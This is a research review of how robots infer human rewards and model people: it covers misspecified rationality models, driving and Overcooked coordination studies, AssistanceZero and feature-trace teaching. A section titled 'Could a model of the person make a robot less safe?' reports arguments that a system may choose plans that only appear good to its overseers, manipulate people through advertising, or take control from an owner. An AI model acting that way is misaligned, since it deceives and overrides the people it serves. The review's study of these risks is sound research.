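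Suppose an owner picks the better of two paths 70% of the time, regardless of how much better it is. The better path is worth five points more on a desk with a laptop and one point more on a desk with a newspaper. A robot that assumes $\beta = 2$ infers that the difference is 0.42 points on both desks, since $1/(1+e^{-2 \times 0.42}) \approx 0.7$. It will choose the right path on each desk, but if it has time for only one detour, it will have no reason to put the laptop first.

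None of the standard models guarantees the right behaviour if the robot is wrong about how actions change the world or how heavily the person discounts later rewards. Skalse and Abate found the result about discounting surprising, because researchers often choose the discount rate somewhat arbitrarily. Their strict standard requires the best behaviour to be exactly the same, and they expected a nearly correct discount rate to give nearly correct behaviour. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) replaces this yes-or-no standard with a distance that is zero when two reward functions rank all policies alike. The results suggest that very mild errors in the model of the person can still lead to very large errors in the reward.

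*Human irrationality* (Chan, Critch and Dragan, 2021) describes a simulated person who plans only a few steps ahead on a grid and heads for a nearby reward without noticing a better one further away. A robot that assumes noisy rationality infers that the nearby reward must be almost as good as the distant one. In random simulated tasks and a driving task, using the wrong model of the person harmed the robot's learning far more than differences in the kind of irrationality did. When the robot's model included the right kind of irrationality, the robot sometimes learned more than it would have from a perfectly rational person.

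Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) are more optimistic in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, although they prove a worst case. For any task with continuous actions and any set of demonstrations, there is a possible person whose behaviour is as close as you like to the robot's model, but whose true reward is very far from the one the robot infers. They construct this person by greatly raising the probability of the exact recorded actions, within ranges so narrow that the person's overall behaviour hardly changes. The owner would, for example, strongly favour moving the mug exactly the recorded distance over distances slightly longer or shorter.

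Real people are unlikely to be like that, so Hong and colleagues look for conditions that exclude such cases. Their main condition, strong log-concavity, roughly means that when the reward for an option keeps rising, an action that has become less attractive doesn't become attractive again. If someone already prefers chocolate to vanilla, making the chocolate better shouldn't make them switch to vanilla. Under this condition,

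$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert \tilde\theta - \theta^* \rVert^2 \le \frac{2}{c}\, D$$

where $\tilde\theta$ and $\theta^*$ are the inferred and true reward weights, $D$ is the average difference between the person's action probabilities and the model's (the Kullback-Leibler divergence), and $c$ says how strongly the condition holds. Halving the error in the model of the person then halves the upper limit on the expected error in the reward.

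They tested this with simulated people who were short-sighted or underestimated how often their movements would go wrong. They also collected demonstrations from ten people playing Lunar Lander, a game about steering a spacecraft onto a landing pad. The players often failed to allow for gravity and crashed before they had moved far enough sideways. The researchers trained a policy to imitate the players, then adjusted the assumed model in steps, from a near-perfect player towards this policy. As the model became more accurate, the error in the inferred reward fell.

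Skalse and Abate (2024) object to how Hong and colleagues measure that error. Laptop weights of 0.01 and −0.01 are very close but can lead to opposite behaviour. Multiplying every weight by 100 greatly changes the reward function without changing which behaviour is best. They also object that Hong and colleagues assume a single reward function fits the data best, which isn't true in most real cases. Log-concavity can fail even in simple tasks, as Hong and colleagues show in their own navigation example.

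Both sets of results can be right, because one is about guarantees and the other is mostly about typical errors. A robot with a few well-chosen features is closer to the situations Hong and colleagues tested. But the only unknown in their Lunar Lander test was the position of the landing pad, so it is weak evidence about a robot that has to discover what matters to its owner.

### The robot that knows only path length

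The robot can also be wrong about which things a person might care about. Suppose the owner keeps pushing the arm off the 0.8-metre straight path onto the 1.0-metre detour to protect the laptop, but the robot's only feature is path length. It considers three explanations, none of which involves the laptop. The owner might like long paths, gaining five points per metre, or dislike them, losing five points per metre, with $\beta = 2$ in both cases. Or the owner might choose at random, with $\beta = 0$.

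| What the robot has seen | Likes long paths | Dislikes long paths | Chooses at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 25% | 25% | 50% |
| Three detours around a laptop | 73% | 0.2% | 27% |
| The same, then three straight paths on empty desks | 3% | 3% | 93% |

After three pushes, the robot infers that the owner probably likes long paths, and it would take the pointless 2.0-metre loop around the desk if it could. Once it has also seen the owner choose the straight path on three empty desks, it treats all six choices as noise, although the owner was perfectly consistent. This is an extreme case of the representation misalignment discussed earlier.

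The last column is also the basis for a fix. As in Dragan's proposal, the robot treats the inferred $\beta$ as a measure of confidence, and a low value means a feature may be missing. Bobu and Peng describe using several neural networks trained in the same way instead. If the networks' outputs differ for a situation, it is probably unlike anything in their training data. Once the robot detects a possible problem, it can ignore the push, learn from it in proportion to its confidence, or stop and ask the person to teach it what is missing.

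The table also shows where this method fails. After three detours, the robot's confidence rises because path length happens to explain the pushes. Bobu and Peng call this feature confusion. It is most likely when a robot's representation is very flexible, since some combination of features can explain almost any single push. The robot can discover the mistake only by seeing more varied situations, which in this example had to include some empty desks.

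Low confidence can also have more than one cause. An owner who chose at random could produce the bottom row of the table, and then teaching the robot about laptops would not help. More data could help distinguish random choices from a missing feature, but Bobu and Peng point out that a robot in the middle of a task may have only a few observations. The robot could also have the right feature but have learned it badly. In that case it needs more examples of that feature, and asking the owner to teach a new one would waste their time.

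### Learning how people go wrong

A robot could learn what kinds of mistakes people make instead of treating mistakes as noise. Shah and colleagues (2019) tried this in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases for Reward Inference*, using a flexible planner that learns a person's biases from their behaviour on many similar tasks. Such a planner can get around Armstrong and Mindermann's result by starting out close to noisy rationality or by learning from tasks whose rewards the researchers already know. Hong and colleagues report that Shah and colleagues found it difficult to learn biases without such prior knowledge.

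Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018), in *Where Do You Think You're Going?*, made the problem easier by considering only one kind of mistake. They assume that people act sensibly given their beliefs about how a system moves, but that these beliefs may be false. For example, the owner pushes hard because they overestimate the arm's weight, and a robot that doesn't know this would conclude that they want the mug far away.

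In their method, the robot first watches the person do tasks with known goals. For the arm, the owner might be asked to push the mug to several marked spots. The robot then searches for a version of the physics in which the person's actions would have made sense. In a new task, it uses this imagined physics to infer where the person is trying to go, then takes the actions that get there under the real physics.

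Even when the robot knows the owner's goal, one task isn't enough to infer what the owner believes. The robot could explain anything the owner does by supposing they believe every push sends the mug straight to the marked spot. Reddy and colleagues rule out such explanations by using several tasks, or by assuming that the person's beliefs are fairly close to the truth.

Researchers tested the method on 12 people playing Lunar Lander with nine possible landing sites. The physics it inferred from their play ran more slowly than the real game, which fits the researchers' impression that players underestimated gravity. When the computer used the inferred physics to correct their controls, players landed successfully significantly more often and crashed significantly less often. On a seven-point scale, their agreement that the game carried out their *intended* actions rose from 2.75 to 5.25, while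 their agreement that it carried out their actions rose less, from 4.83 to 5.50.

Reddy and colleagues also used the method to infer rewards in a simulated grid. The standard approach, which assumes that people understand the physics correctly, failed to learn the rewards from misguided demonstrations. Their method succeeded by first inferring the demonstrator's beliefs about the physics from tasks with known rewards. A method that tried to learn beliefs and rewards together did better than chance but much worse than theirs. They cite Armstrong and Mindermann's analysis in support of this result.

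The method requires someone to provide tasks with known goals. It also requires the person's beliefs to stay the same, which is unlikely while they are still learning to use the robot. In the tasks with continuous movement, the imagined physics had at most seven adjustable numbers. Some owners of a home robot would also make mistakes for other reasons, such as haste.

Another possibility is that people are more careful in some situations than in others. Lerner (2024), in *Boltzmann State-Dependent Rationality*, replaces the single $\beta$ with one that depends on the state:

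$$P(\xi) \propto \exp\Big(-\sum_{s \in \xi} \beta(s)\, \theta \cdot \phi(s)\Big)$$

where $\phi(s)$ contains the features of state $s$ and $\theta$ says how costly each one is. An owner might guide the arm accurately in open space but struggle in a cramped corner, and the robot should then learn less from what they do in the corner.

The robot cannot separate $\beta(s)$ from the cost because the formula contains only their product, so halving either one has the same effect. If an owner lets the mug pass close to the laptop, they may not mind the risk, or they may find the arm hard to control there. Reversing both signs also leaves the probabilities unchanged, so the same behavior fits an owner who wants a wet laptop but tends to act against that wish.

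Lerner acknowledges that data from one person can't separate what that person wants from how skilled they are. Lerner proposes observing several people who have the same goal but different skills, and treating whatever they share as the reward. This could work in a factory where everyone assembles the same part, but two owners at the same desk may differ in how much they care about the laptop as well as in skill. The evidence is also very limited so far. The method seemed to recover the right numbers from artificial agents in a small grid, but Lerner didn't run the planned experiments with human data.

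### Could a model of the person make a robot less safe?

Ramana Kumar and Scott Garrabrant (2019) argue in *Thoughts on Human Models* that human models can be a safety risk in themselves, not only when they are wrong. They use the term broadly, to include learned approximations of what people value, approve of or do. They are concerned with future AI systems much more capable than a robot arm.

One of Kumar and Garrabrant's main arguments is that modelling people can make a system's plans harder to check. If a system knows little about people, engineers who inspect a bad plan before it is carried out will probably see that it is bad, because nothing has shaped it to please them. If the system chose the plan using a model of what people approve of, the plan may look good without being good. The model has the same blind spots as the engineers, so their approval is weaker evidence that the plan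 is safe. Kumar and Garrabrant also worry that a very detailed model of a person could contain something that behaves like an agent or has experiences that matter morally. They recommend putting more work into systems that can be useful without modelling people.

Armstrong and Mindermann also warn that it might be easier for a system that chooses actions by their expected reward to change people than to serve them. In their mild example, a system shows people manipulative advertisements and then infers from their purchases that they really like the products. A robot that models its owner as irrational might also take control away from the owner to bring about what it infers the owner wants.

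Kumar and Garrabrant acknowledge that avoiding human models is difficult, because many useful tasks depend on what people want and a system can pick up information about people from its training data even if nobody intends it to. End-to-end learning therefore doesn't solve the problem. A network that has learned from 100 demonstrations when to hand someone a screwdriver has also learned something about people, and that information would be harder to find and remove than a separate module.

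A model that separates wants from behaviour may also be necessary for noticing manipulation. Armstrong and Mindermann suggest that a system overrides someone's preferences when it puts them in a situation where their own actions serve those preferences badly. A robot that only predicts behaviour can't detect this, because it sees a person buying something but can't represent that they might regret it. However, the definition is too broad, because it would count a robot as overriding its owner's preferences whenever the robot fails to make the owner perfectly rational. It also doesn't capture the idea that people are entitled to make their own decisions.

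The safety argument is weak in the mug example, because a robot that stores two weights for its owner can't use them to mislead anyone. It applies more to assistants built on large pretrained models, which can predict how people will react to what they say. But a household robot still needs information about people, because without it the robot would have no reason to keep the coffee away from the laptop.

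## Whether modelling the person helps a robot act alongside people

Armstrong and Mindermann's result does not prevent a robot from coordinating with people. The owner who wants a dry laptop and the self-defeating owner who wants a wet one move their arms in the same way, so a robot that only has to reach past them can treat them alike. The practical question is which kind of model of the person, if any, helps the robot act well, and how much data the robot needs.

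### A merge that needs the other driver's help

Swamy and colleagues built the 2020 revision of their driving study around a lane change. A robot car in the middle of three lanes has to move left because two trucks ahead block the middle and right lanes. A second car starts behind the robot, in the middle or left lane. The robot can let this car pass and merge behind it, or merge in front, which works only if the other driver makes room. Merging in front earns more reward because the robot loses less time.

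The other driver is a program, and no real people took part. The program plans five steps ahead, carries out the first step and plans again. Its goals are to keep away from the robot car, stay in the middle of a lane, make progress, drive smoothly and stay on the road. It also receives the robot's plan in advance, which Swamy and colleagues compare to reading the robot's mind.

The theory-of-mind robot assumes exactly this kind of driver and has to learn only the five weights, $\theta$. If $u_R$ is the robot's plan and $u_H$ is the driver's, the robot predicts

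$$u_H^*(u_R) = \arg\max_{u_H} R_H(u_H, u_R; \theta)$$

and chooses its own plan with that prediction in mind:

$$u_R^* = \arg\max_{u_R} R_R\big(u_R,\; u_H^*(u_R)\big).$$

The black-box robot plans in the same way, but a neural network supplies the prediction of $u_H$. Swamy and colleagues trained this network on three kinds of data:

- Off-policy data are recordings of the driver near a car that travels at constant speed. The theory-of-mind robot learns its weights from the same recordings.
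- On-policy data come from the robot's own driving. As in DAgger, the robot alternates between acting and retraining.
- Idealised exploration adds recordings of a robot that already has a perfect model of the driver. Swamy and colleagues admit that this is a kind of cheating, but suggest that recordings of people driving around each other might sometimes do the same job.

They also trained a model-free robot, which learns a policy by trial and error and makes no predictions about the driver. Before the comparison, both the theory-of-mind model and the network learned the basics from recordings of the driver alone on the road.

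### Why the black-box robots kept waiting

The theory-of-mind robot merged in front of the other car before it had any data on how the driver reacts to other cars. The black-box robot began by letting the other car pass, although the two models made very similar predictions at this stage. The difference lay in how each prediction changed when the robot changed its plan. The planner improves a plan through small adjustments, and the effect of an adjustment on the robot's reward is

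$$\frac{dR_R}{du_R} = \frac{\partial R_R}{\partial u_R} + \frac{\partial R_R}{\partial u_H}\,\frac{du_H}{du_R}.$$

The last factor is the driver's response to the robot. In the theory-of-mind model, the driver slows down when the robot moves closer, because the model includes a penalty for being close. The network was trained only on data from a driver with nobody else around, so its value for this factor was close to zero. The planner using the network therefore predicted that the driver wouldn't brake if the robot merged in front.

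Off-policy data didn't change this. A car that passes at constant speed affects the driver only mildly, and the network couldn't extrapolate from that to the strong effect of a car cutting in. The theory-of-mind model could, because it computes the driver's best plan for each new situation.

With on-policy training, the robot didn't expect the driver to make room, so it waited. The other car then drove past, so the network got no examples of a driver making room and the robot kept waiting. Idealised exploration supplied those examples, but the network needed about ten times as much data as the theory-of-mind model. Swamy and colleagues write that the robot trained this way eventually reached the same performance, though they report that on average it still let the other car pass first.

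The model-free robot needed several orders of magnitude more data than the others and never came close to their performance. It also had to learn how cars move, while the researchers gave the other robots that information. It explored by adding random noise to its controls, though a tight merge requires precise steering.

This comparison is a best case for the theory-of-mind robot, because the simulated driver matched its assumptions exactly. The robot's early success also depended on its starting weights. Recordings of a driver alone on the road contain no information about how much the driver minds other cars, but the robot's weight on closeness happened not to end up at zero. Swamy and colleagues point out that the theory-of-mind robot could also have got stuck if it had started with different weights and learned from recordings in which it had no influence on the driver.

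### Wrong predictions that helped

Real drivers won't match any model exactly, so Swamy and colleagues built eight simulated drivers that break the model's assumptions. One can't see cars in its blind spots, one swerves out of its lane as soon as the robot angles towards it, and one plans only one step ahead. Another judges distance differently to the front and the side, another can accelerate and turn only half as hard, and another dislikes having a car in its blind spot. A panicking driver drives slowly and stops whenever another car comes close behind, and an aggressive driver tries to stay in front of the robot.

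The theory-of-mind robot did better than the black-box robot at first with all of these drivers. With enough data, the black-box robot matched it in most cases. The researchers were surprised that the black-box robot never outperformed it, even though they gave the black-box robot data from idealised exploration where possible.

They traced this to the planner, which looks only a short way ahead. Suppose, with invented numbers, that merging in front of the aggressive driver gains 2 points of progress within the planning horizon and 6 more afterwards, but loses 3 points for getting dangerously close. A robot with an accurate model calculates 2 − 3 = −1 and waits. The theory-of-mind robot wrongly predicts that the driver will slow down, which would reduce the penalty to 1, so it calculates 2 − 1 = +1 and merges. Over the whole drive, the merge is worth 2 + 6 − 3 = 5 points. The wrong prediction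 made up for the short horizon, and the robot with the accurate model would also have merged if its planner had looked further ahead.

The same thing limited the black-box robot, whose predictions sometimes improved without leading to better plans. Swamy and colleagues warn that in another task, a theory-of-mind model's errors could just as easily worsen the effects of a short planning horizon. The benefit here also depends on their reward function, and few passengers would want a car that relies on misjudging an aggressive driver to merge safely.

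In a further test, the researchers trained both models on the original driver and tried them on the modified ones without retraining. The theory-of-mind robot generally coped better, partly because the short-sighted driver, the panicking driver and the one with weaker controls all drove more slowly, which made it easier to merge in front of them. The theory-of-mind robot kept trying to merge and earned even more reward than with the original driver. The network received inputs unlike its training data and made poor predictions.

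### Two versions of the study

In the first version of the study, from January 2019, Swamy and colleagues concluded that black-box methods "eventually dominate" given enough interaction data. That version used a different task, in which the robot started behind the other car and its reward gave progress ten times as much weight as the simulated driver's did. The robot's best strategy was to get the driver to move over.

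With a driver who matched the assumptions, the theory-of-mind robot again did best. The network trained on off-policy data never learned to pass, but the one trained on-policy almost matched the theory-of-mind robot, with about a hundred times as much data. The modified drivers, which didn't yet include the aggressive one, produced this pattern:

| Simulated driver | Result in the 2019 version |
|---|---|
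| Has blind spots, swerves early, or guards its blind spot | Theory-of-mind robot stayed ahead |
| Has weaker controls | Theory-of-mind robot stayed ahead, but both did worse |
| Judges distance differently by direction | Black-box robot overtook after about 900 samples |
| Looks one step ahead | Black-box robot overtook after about 500 samples |
| Panics | Black-box robot did far better |

With the short-sighted driver, the theory-of-mind robot stopped improving after about 250 samples, when the black-box robot was still hitting the other car. By 2,500 samples, the black-box robot had learned to push the other car aside without fully changing lanes, a response the theory-of-mind model couldn't represent.

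The researchers then switched to a task in which predictions mattered more. That change probably also explains why on-policy training worked in 2019 and failed in 2020. A robot that is in a hurry and starts behind another car will drive up to it even with a bad model, and will then see how the driver reacts. In the merge task, a bad model makes the robot hang back, so it sees no reaction to learn from.

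In both versions, the theory-of-mind robot did better when data were scarce and when the driver changed after training. With plenty of data, black-box models did better in the earlier experiment but not in the 2020 one. Swamy and colleagues still expected black-box models to do better in most tasks if the data came from the right situations.

Some theories of mind are more accurate than others, so the choice isn't only between a theory-of-mind model and a black box. *When Humans Aren't Optimal* (2020) compared how well two such theories predicted real participants' driving decisions at a traffic light that might turn red. A model that allowed for people's attitudes to risk predicted these decisions better than noisy rationality did, particularly when people chose badly. Both models could predict what people would do when the light turned red often. The comparison measured prediction accuracy,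 which in the merge task was an unreliable guide to how well the robot drove.

### Cooking with a stranger

Much of the evidence from real people comes from a simplified version of the video game Overcooked, in which two cooks share a kitchen. They put three onions in a pot, wait for the soup to cook, put it in a dish and deliver it, as many times as they can before time runs out. The computer-controlled cooks are only software, so the game leaves out most of the difficulties of a physical robot. But the kitchens are cramped, and the players have to settle who does what and which way to walk around the counter.

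Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019) created this version in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*. They wanted to test self-play, in which an agent learns by playing with copies of itself. Self-play had produced expert-level agents for competitive games such as Go, but they argue that it has a weakness that shows up in cooperative games. In their competitive example, the agent expects its opponent to play perfectly, which would give the agent a score of 3. If the opponent makes a mistake, the agent gets 7. In their cooperative example, the agent makes the move that is worth 8 if its partner plays perfectly. If the partner makes a mistake, both get 1, the worst possible result.

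The researchers recorded about 16 games between pairs of people in each of five kitchens. They split the recordings in two and used behaviour cloning to train a black-box human model on each half. A new agent learned by trial and error to cooperate with one model, and the other stood in for a person during testing. They compared the new agent with three others: one trained by self-play, one trained in a population of agents that played with each other, and a cloned human model.

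The self-play and population agents did very well with partners like themselves, but when paired with the stand-in for a person, they struggled even to match the cloned model. The agent that had practised with a human model did much better with the stand-in.

Carroll and colleagues then recruited 60 people online, each of whom played with one type of agent in all five kitchens. The agent trained with a human model scored higher than both alternatives in three kitchens and about as well as the better one in the other two. Overall, it scored significantly higher than both the self-play agent (p = 0.01) and the population agent (p < 0.01), but its advantage was smaller than in simulation. The researchers suggest that real people learn to work around an inflexible partner, which the stand-in couldn't do. For example, self-play agents often would walk only clockwise, or only anticlockwise, and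 kept bumping into people until the people gave way. The human model was also very poor in two of the kitchens.

Only the training process in this experiment uses the explicit human model. The finished agent is an ordinary policy that doesn't separately predict what its partner will do. The researchers also tested a planner that used a human model during play. It performed well with an exact model of the stand-in, but with the model trained on the other half of the recordings it could do much worse and get stuck in loops. A slightly wrong model harmed planning more than it harmed trial-and-error training.

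The human model may have helped only because its erratic play gave the agent more varied practice. Carroll and colleagues thought this unlikely, partly because the agent trained in a population had also failed. But their population method may have produced agents that all played alike.

### Varied partners instead of human data

Strouse, McKee and colleagues (2021), in *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*, tested whether training with a variety of artificial partners would be enough to prepare an agent to work with people. Their method, Fictitious Co-Play, first trains 32 self-play agents separately, so that they settle on different habits. It saves a copy of each at the start, middle and end of training, which gives 96 partners ranging from incompetent to expert. A new agent then learns to cooperate with all 96, and because these partners no longer change, it has to adapt to them.

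The new agent did much better for having practised with unskilled partners. In tests with a stand-in for a person, the agent and its partner made 10.6 deliveries per game, compared with 4.7 when the agent had practised only with fully trained partners. In tests with an untrained partner, they made 8.6, compared with 1.0. One likely reason is that people spend much of the game standing still, as untrained agents do but expert self-play agents don't.

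In the main study, 114 people each played 20 one-minute games with changing partners and earned ten cents per dish. They made significantly more deliveries with the Fictitious Co-Play agent than with a self-play agent, a population agent or an agent trained with a human model in the style of Carroll and colleagues (p < 0.001 in each case). They also preferred it to all three, though only narrowly to the one trained with a human model (p = 0.047). Where a kitchen had two pots, people and the Fictitious Co-Play agent used both about equally, while the other agents strongly favoured one.

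So an agent can learn to work with people without any data on people. The method still assumes that people's habits and skills fall roughly within the range of the artificial partners. It also needs a billion steps of simulated play for each agent. The human model it beat was simple. Strouse and colleagues had about 12,000 steps of human play per kitchen, compared with 18,000 in the earlier study, and split them between two models. They suggest that combining varied partners with human-like ones might work better than using either alone.

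*Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023) trained an agent on conventions deliberately chosen to differ from each other. In an Overcooked study with real people, this was the only agent to beat the average score of 3.25 that people achieved with an expert human partner (p = 0.045). An analysis of those games found that people followed several conventions.

### Many kitchens instead of many partners

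Carroll and colleagues also suggested that self-play might work if a single agent had to cope with arbitrary kitchens, because it couldn't rely on habits suited to only one kitchen. Jha, Carvalho and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination*.

Jha and colleagues used a small game in which two players earn points by standing on different green squares. One pair of agents trained together may learn that red goes up and blue goes down, while another pair may learn the opposite. If red from the first pair plays with blue from the second, both go to the same square. An agent trained with varied partners can learn to go up when its partner goes down, but this rule fails when the squares move. Jha and colleagues instead trained their agent on games in which the squares and the players' starting positions changed every time. It scored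 0.931 with unfamiliar partners on a layout it had never seen, where a perfect responder would have scored 0.955.

For Overcooked, Jha and colleagues wrote a program that can generate about $10^{17}$ different workable kitchens. They trained an agent on these by self-play and compared it with agents trained by ordinary self-play, Fictitious Co-Play and a method called E3T. E3T makes the agent's practice partner partly random and trains an extra network to predict the partner's actions. By the definition used here, this predictor is an explicit black-box model of the partner. In 100 new kitchens, the E3T and Fictitious Co-Play agents scored zero. However, Jha and colleagues had trained those agents on one kitchen each, whereas Strouse and colleagues' original Fictitious Co-Play agent had learned all five.

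Eighty people then played with the agents, 40 in each of two standard kitchens. The many-kitchen agent had never seen either kitchen, but its teams scored significantly higher than those with Fictitious Co-Play agents that had trained in those kitchens (p < 0.001). Teams with E3T agents, which had also trained there, scored highest. The study doesn't show how much of E3T's lead came from predicting the partner and how much from practising in the right kitchen or with a partly random partner.

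People's ratings of the agents did not match the agents' scores. They rated the many-kitchen agent as the most adaptive, the most enjoyable to work with and the least frustrating, and it collided with them least often. They rated a version with extra practice in the test kitchen significantly better than E3T (p < 0.01). Jha and colleagues suggest that the many-kitchen agent lost points because it adapted even to people who were playing badly and moved out of their way. In a home, people might gladly accept a robot that gets somewhat less done if it collides with them less often.

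Combining this variety of kitchens with E3T lowered the score in the standard kitchens to 28, from 131 for the many-kitchen agent alone, possibly because the combined agent needed a larger network and longer training. The many-kitchen agent couldn't learn without memory, which would let it keep track of what its partner tends to do. It may therefore have learned an implicit model of its partner, but the experiment didn't test for one.

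### When only the person knows the goal

All these Overcooked agents are given the goal in advance: to deliver as much soup as possible. Strouse and colleagues acknowledge that their method needs a known, fixed reward and doesn't infer what people want. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) gives an example of how this can go wrong. In a kitchen with both onions and tomatoes, onion soup is the quickest way to earn points, so every artificial partner makes it. A person who dislikes onions may make tomato soup instead, and a Fictitious Co-Play agent spoils it. Training with more partners of the same kind wouldn't help, since they would all make onion soup too.

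In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) studied an assistant that helps a person build a house in a version of the block-building game Minecraft. The assistant cannot see the plan for the house. The pair gains a point for each correct change to a block and loses a point for each wrong one. This is an assistance game, like the example with paperclips and staples, but it has more than $10^{400}$ possible goals, while earlier studies had fewer than 20.

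The researchers first tried model-free learning, training the assistant with a simulated person who had learned to build by imitating human players. The assistant learned to do almost nothing. At first, most of the blocks it placed were in the wrong position and lost points, so it stopped placing them before it had learned to work out the plan. The simulated person's actions also affected the points, so it was harder for the assistant to tell whether its own actions had helped.

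AssistanceZero separates prediction from action. It extends AlphaZero, which combines a neural network with a search through possible future moves. AssistanceZero's network also predicts the person's next actions and the reward for each possible change, and the search uses both predictions to choose what to do. The table gives average results with the simulated person over 1,000 houses not in the training data.

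| Assistant | House completed | Simulated person's block changes | Share of the house built by the assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.8% | 200 | – |
| Best model-free version | 74.1% | 191 | 7.2% |
| AssistanceZero | 79.8% | 158 | 27.0% |
| AssistanceZero, no search in use | 80.2% | 158 | 27.3% |

With AssistanceZero, the simulated person completed more of the house with about a fifth fewer block changes. The last row shows that the trained network chose equally good actions without searching ahead, so the search was needed only for training.

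Real players also needed significantly fewer actions with the assistant than when building alone. They rated it much more helpful than an assistant trained mainly by imitation, and almost as helpful as an expert human. The assistant dug out a foundation after watching the player mark the outline. When it built the walls too high and the player removed one block, it removed the rest of the extra blocks.

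This is strong evidence that an explicit model of the person can be useful on a large scale. The model assumes that the person has a goal, as a theory-of-mind model does, but it learns from data how people act on that goal. Swamy and colleagues had hoped for hybrids of this general kind. The approach still needs a realistic collection of possible goals. Laidlaw and colleagues could use an existing set of houses, but nobody has a similar collection of everything an owner might want done with a mug.

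### How accurate the model has to be

Many inaccuracies in a model of a person make no difference to the robot. Markkula and his co-author Mehmet Dogar want modelling effort to go where it most affects the success of an interaction. They define success in terms of safety, performance and people's satisfaction.

Two kitchen tasks from earlier research required different models of the person. When a person and a robot made tea together, the work went smoothly if the person could quickly tell what the robot was about to do. The robot therefore needed a good model of how people interpret its movements, but a model of how people move their arms would have made no difference. When a robot handed over dishes from a rack, the model of arm movements mattered instead.

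Mistakes also differ in how much harm they do. Markkula and Dogar distinguish what a person prefers to do from what they can do. A robot that makes someone act against their preferences is annoying or inefficient, but it can be dangerous if it demands something they are unable to do. For example, a robot car might brake in a way that requires the driver behind to react faster than any human can.

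Markkula and Dogar suggest imagining that models replace the people in an interaction, and asking how far each aspect of behaviour could be simplified before the outcome changed. For a line of cars in one lane, a crude model that keeps a typical speed and distance may be enough. It should also sometimes react late, as real drivers do, or a car that relies on it won't be defensive enough. When cars change lanes and merge, the modelled drivers also need consistent goals, and they need to signal their intentions and respond to other drivers' signals. Markkula and Dogar regard such requirements as hypotheses, which researchers can test by removing one aspect of a model at a time and measuring how the interaction changes.

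They don't object to machine-learned models as such, but point out that fitting a model to data doesn't identify which aspects of behaviour are important. A model can have a low average error and still get the crucial aspect wrong. In the merge task, the network would have made few errors when tested on recordings of a driver alone on the road, even though it didn't model the driver's response to the robot, which the merge depended on.

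## Which task representations carry over to new tasks and new people

An owner who has taught a robot to keep coffee away from a laptop won't want to teach it again every time something on the desk changes. If the laptop moves, the robot needs a feature that is accurate in places the owner never demonstrated. If a phone appears next to the laptop, the robot needs a feature that covers both. If a housemate asks for coffee, the robot may need the same features with different weights, or a feature that nobody has taught it yet. Most studies test only one of these changes, so a good result is weak evidence that the robot can handle the others.

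### Teaching a single feature

In 2020, Bobu and colleagues built a robot that asked the person for feature traces when it couldn't explain a push. To give a trace, the person guided the arm from a place where the missing feature was strong, such as directly above the laptop, to a place where it was weak. The person repeated this from different heights and in different directions.

The person doesn't have to give the robot any numbers. The robot assumes that the feature gets weaker along each trace, and it uses this to compare pairs of states. If $\phi(s)$ is a neural network's estimate of the feature in state $s$, the probability that $s$ has more of the feature than $s'$ is

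$$P(s \succ s') = \frac{e^{\phi(s)}}{e^{\phi(s)} + e^{\phi(s')}}$$

This is the Bradley-Terry formula again, with a feature in place of the reward, and it allows for an unsteady hand. A trace with 31 states contains 31 × 30 / 2 = 465 pairs with a known order, so ten such traces contain 4,650. The robot also assumes that all traces start at about the same high value and end at about the same low one. For ten traces, this adds 45 pairs of starting states and 45 pairs of end states that should come out equal. Training minimises

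$$-\sum_{s \succ s'} \log P(s \succ s') \;-\; \frac{1}{2}\sum_{s \sim s'} \log\big[P(s \succ s')\,P(s' \succ s)\big]$$

The first sum covers the ordered pairs, and the second is smallest when the two values in each equal pair match. The robot then adds the feature to its list with a weight of zero and uses the push it couldn't explain to give the feature a nonzero weight.

The researchers taught a real robot arm six features and tested them at 10,000 random positions within its reach, many of them far from any trace. Most of the features closely matched the true ones after ten traces. The hardest, which penalised passing between two objects, had only roughly the right shape. When the network received both positions and orientations, it picked up accidental correlations, so they had to give it only one of the two, and choosing which one already gave the robot some information about what matters.

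### Feature traces against demonstrations

Bobu and colleagues compared their method with deep inverse reinforcement learning, which uses a neural network to learn a reward directly from demonstrations. In each of three tasks, the robot was given two features and lacked a third, which was distance from the laptop, the table or the person. One of the given features was irrelevant, to test whether the robot would learn to ignore it. The neural network in the baseline also received the two given features, and the researchers chose its demonstrations to be as informative as possible.

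Feature traces led to more accurate rewards than demonstrations, regardless of the amount of data (p < 0.0001). The reward error kept falling as the robot received more traces, but more demonstrations didn't consistently improve the baseline. The rewards learned from traces also produced better paths between 100 random pairs of start and end points.

These traces came from an expert. In the next study, 12 non-experts gave ten traces for each feature, dragging a simulated arm with a mouse because of the pandemic. The features they taught were much better than an untrained network's and not significantly worse than the expert's (p = 0.096). Rewards learned from these features were also more accurate than the baseline's (p < 0.0001), even though the baseline had expert demonstrations from the physical arm.

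This is good evidence for teaching features separately, but the non-experts did only part of the teaching. The other two features were already correct, and an expert supplied the corrections that set the weights. All the participants had technical backgrounds and knew which feature to teach. Outside the study, someone who has just pushed the arm away may not be able to say what bothered them, or may care about something as vague as comfort.

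In 2022, Bobu and colleagues tried the harder problem of learning a reward with no known features. In tasks with one, two or three features, the robot received up to ten traces and one demonstration per feature, while the baseline received up to ten demonstrations per feature. When experts taught the features, the feature-based rewards were again more accurate overall, although the baseline planned paths just as well when only one simple feature mattered. When non-experts taught the features in simulation, the feature-based rewards had no significant advantage. Bobu and colleagues suspect that the mouse interface caused this, and they point out that the baseline still had expert data from the real arm. The result also suggests that errors in several features can add up and cancel the benefit of teaching them separately.

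### Asking which paths are alike

Feature traces work only if people can break what they care about into parts and teach each one. In *SIRL*, Bobu, Liu and colleagues (2023) asked people an easier question. The robot shows the person three paths, and the person picks the two that are most alike. Suppose one path carries the mug to the left of the laptop, another to the right and a third over the top. The first two cover different parts of the desk, but someone who thinks about spills will probably pair them. They would give the same answer whether they wanted the mug far from the laptop or close to it, so the answer should help the robot learn either preference.

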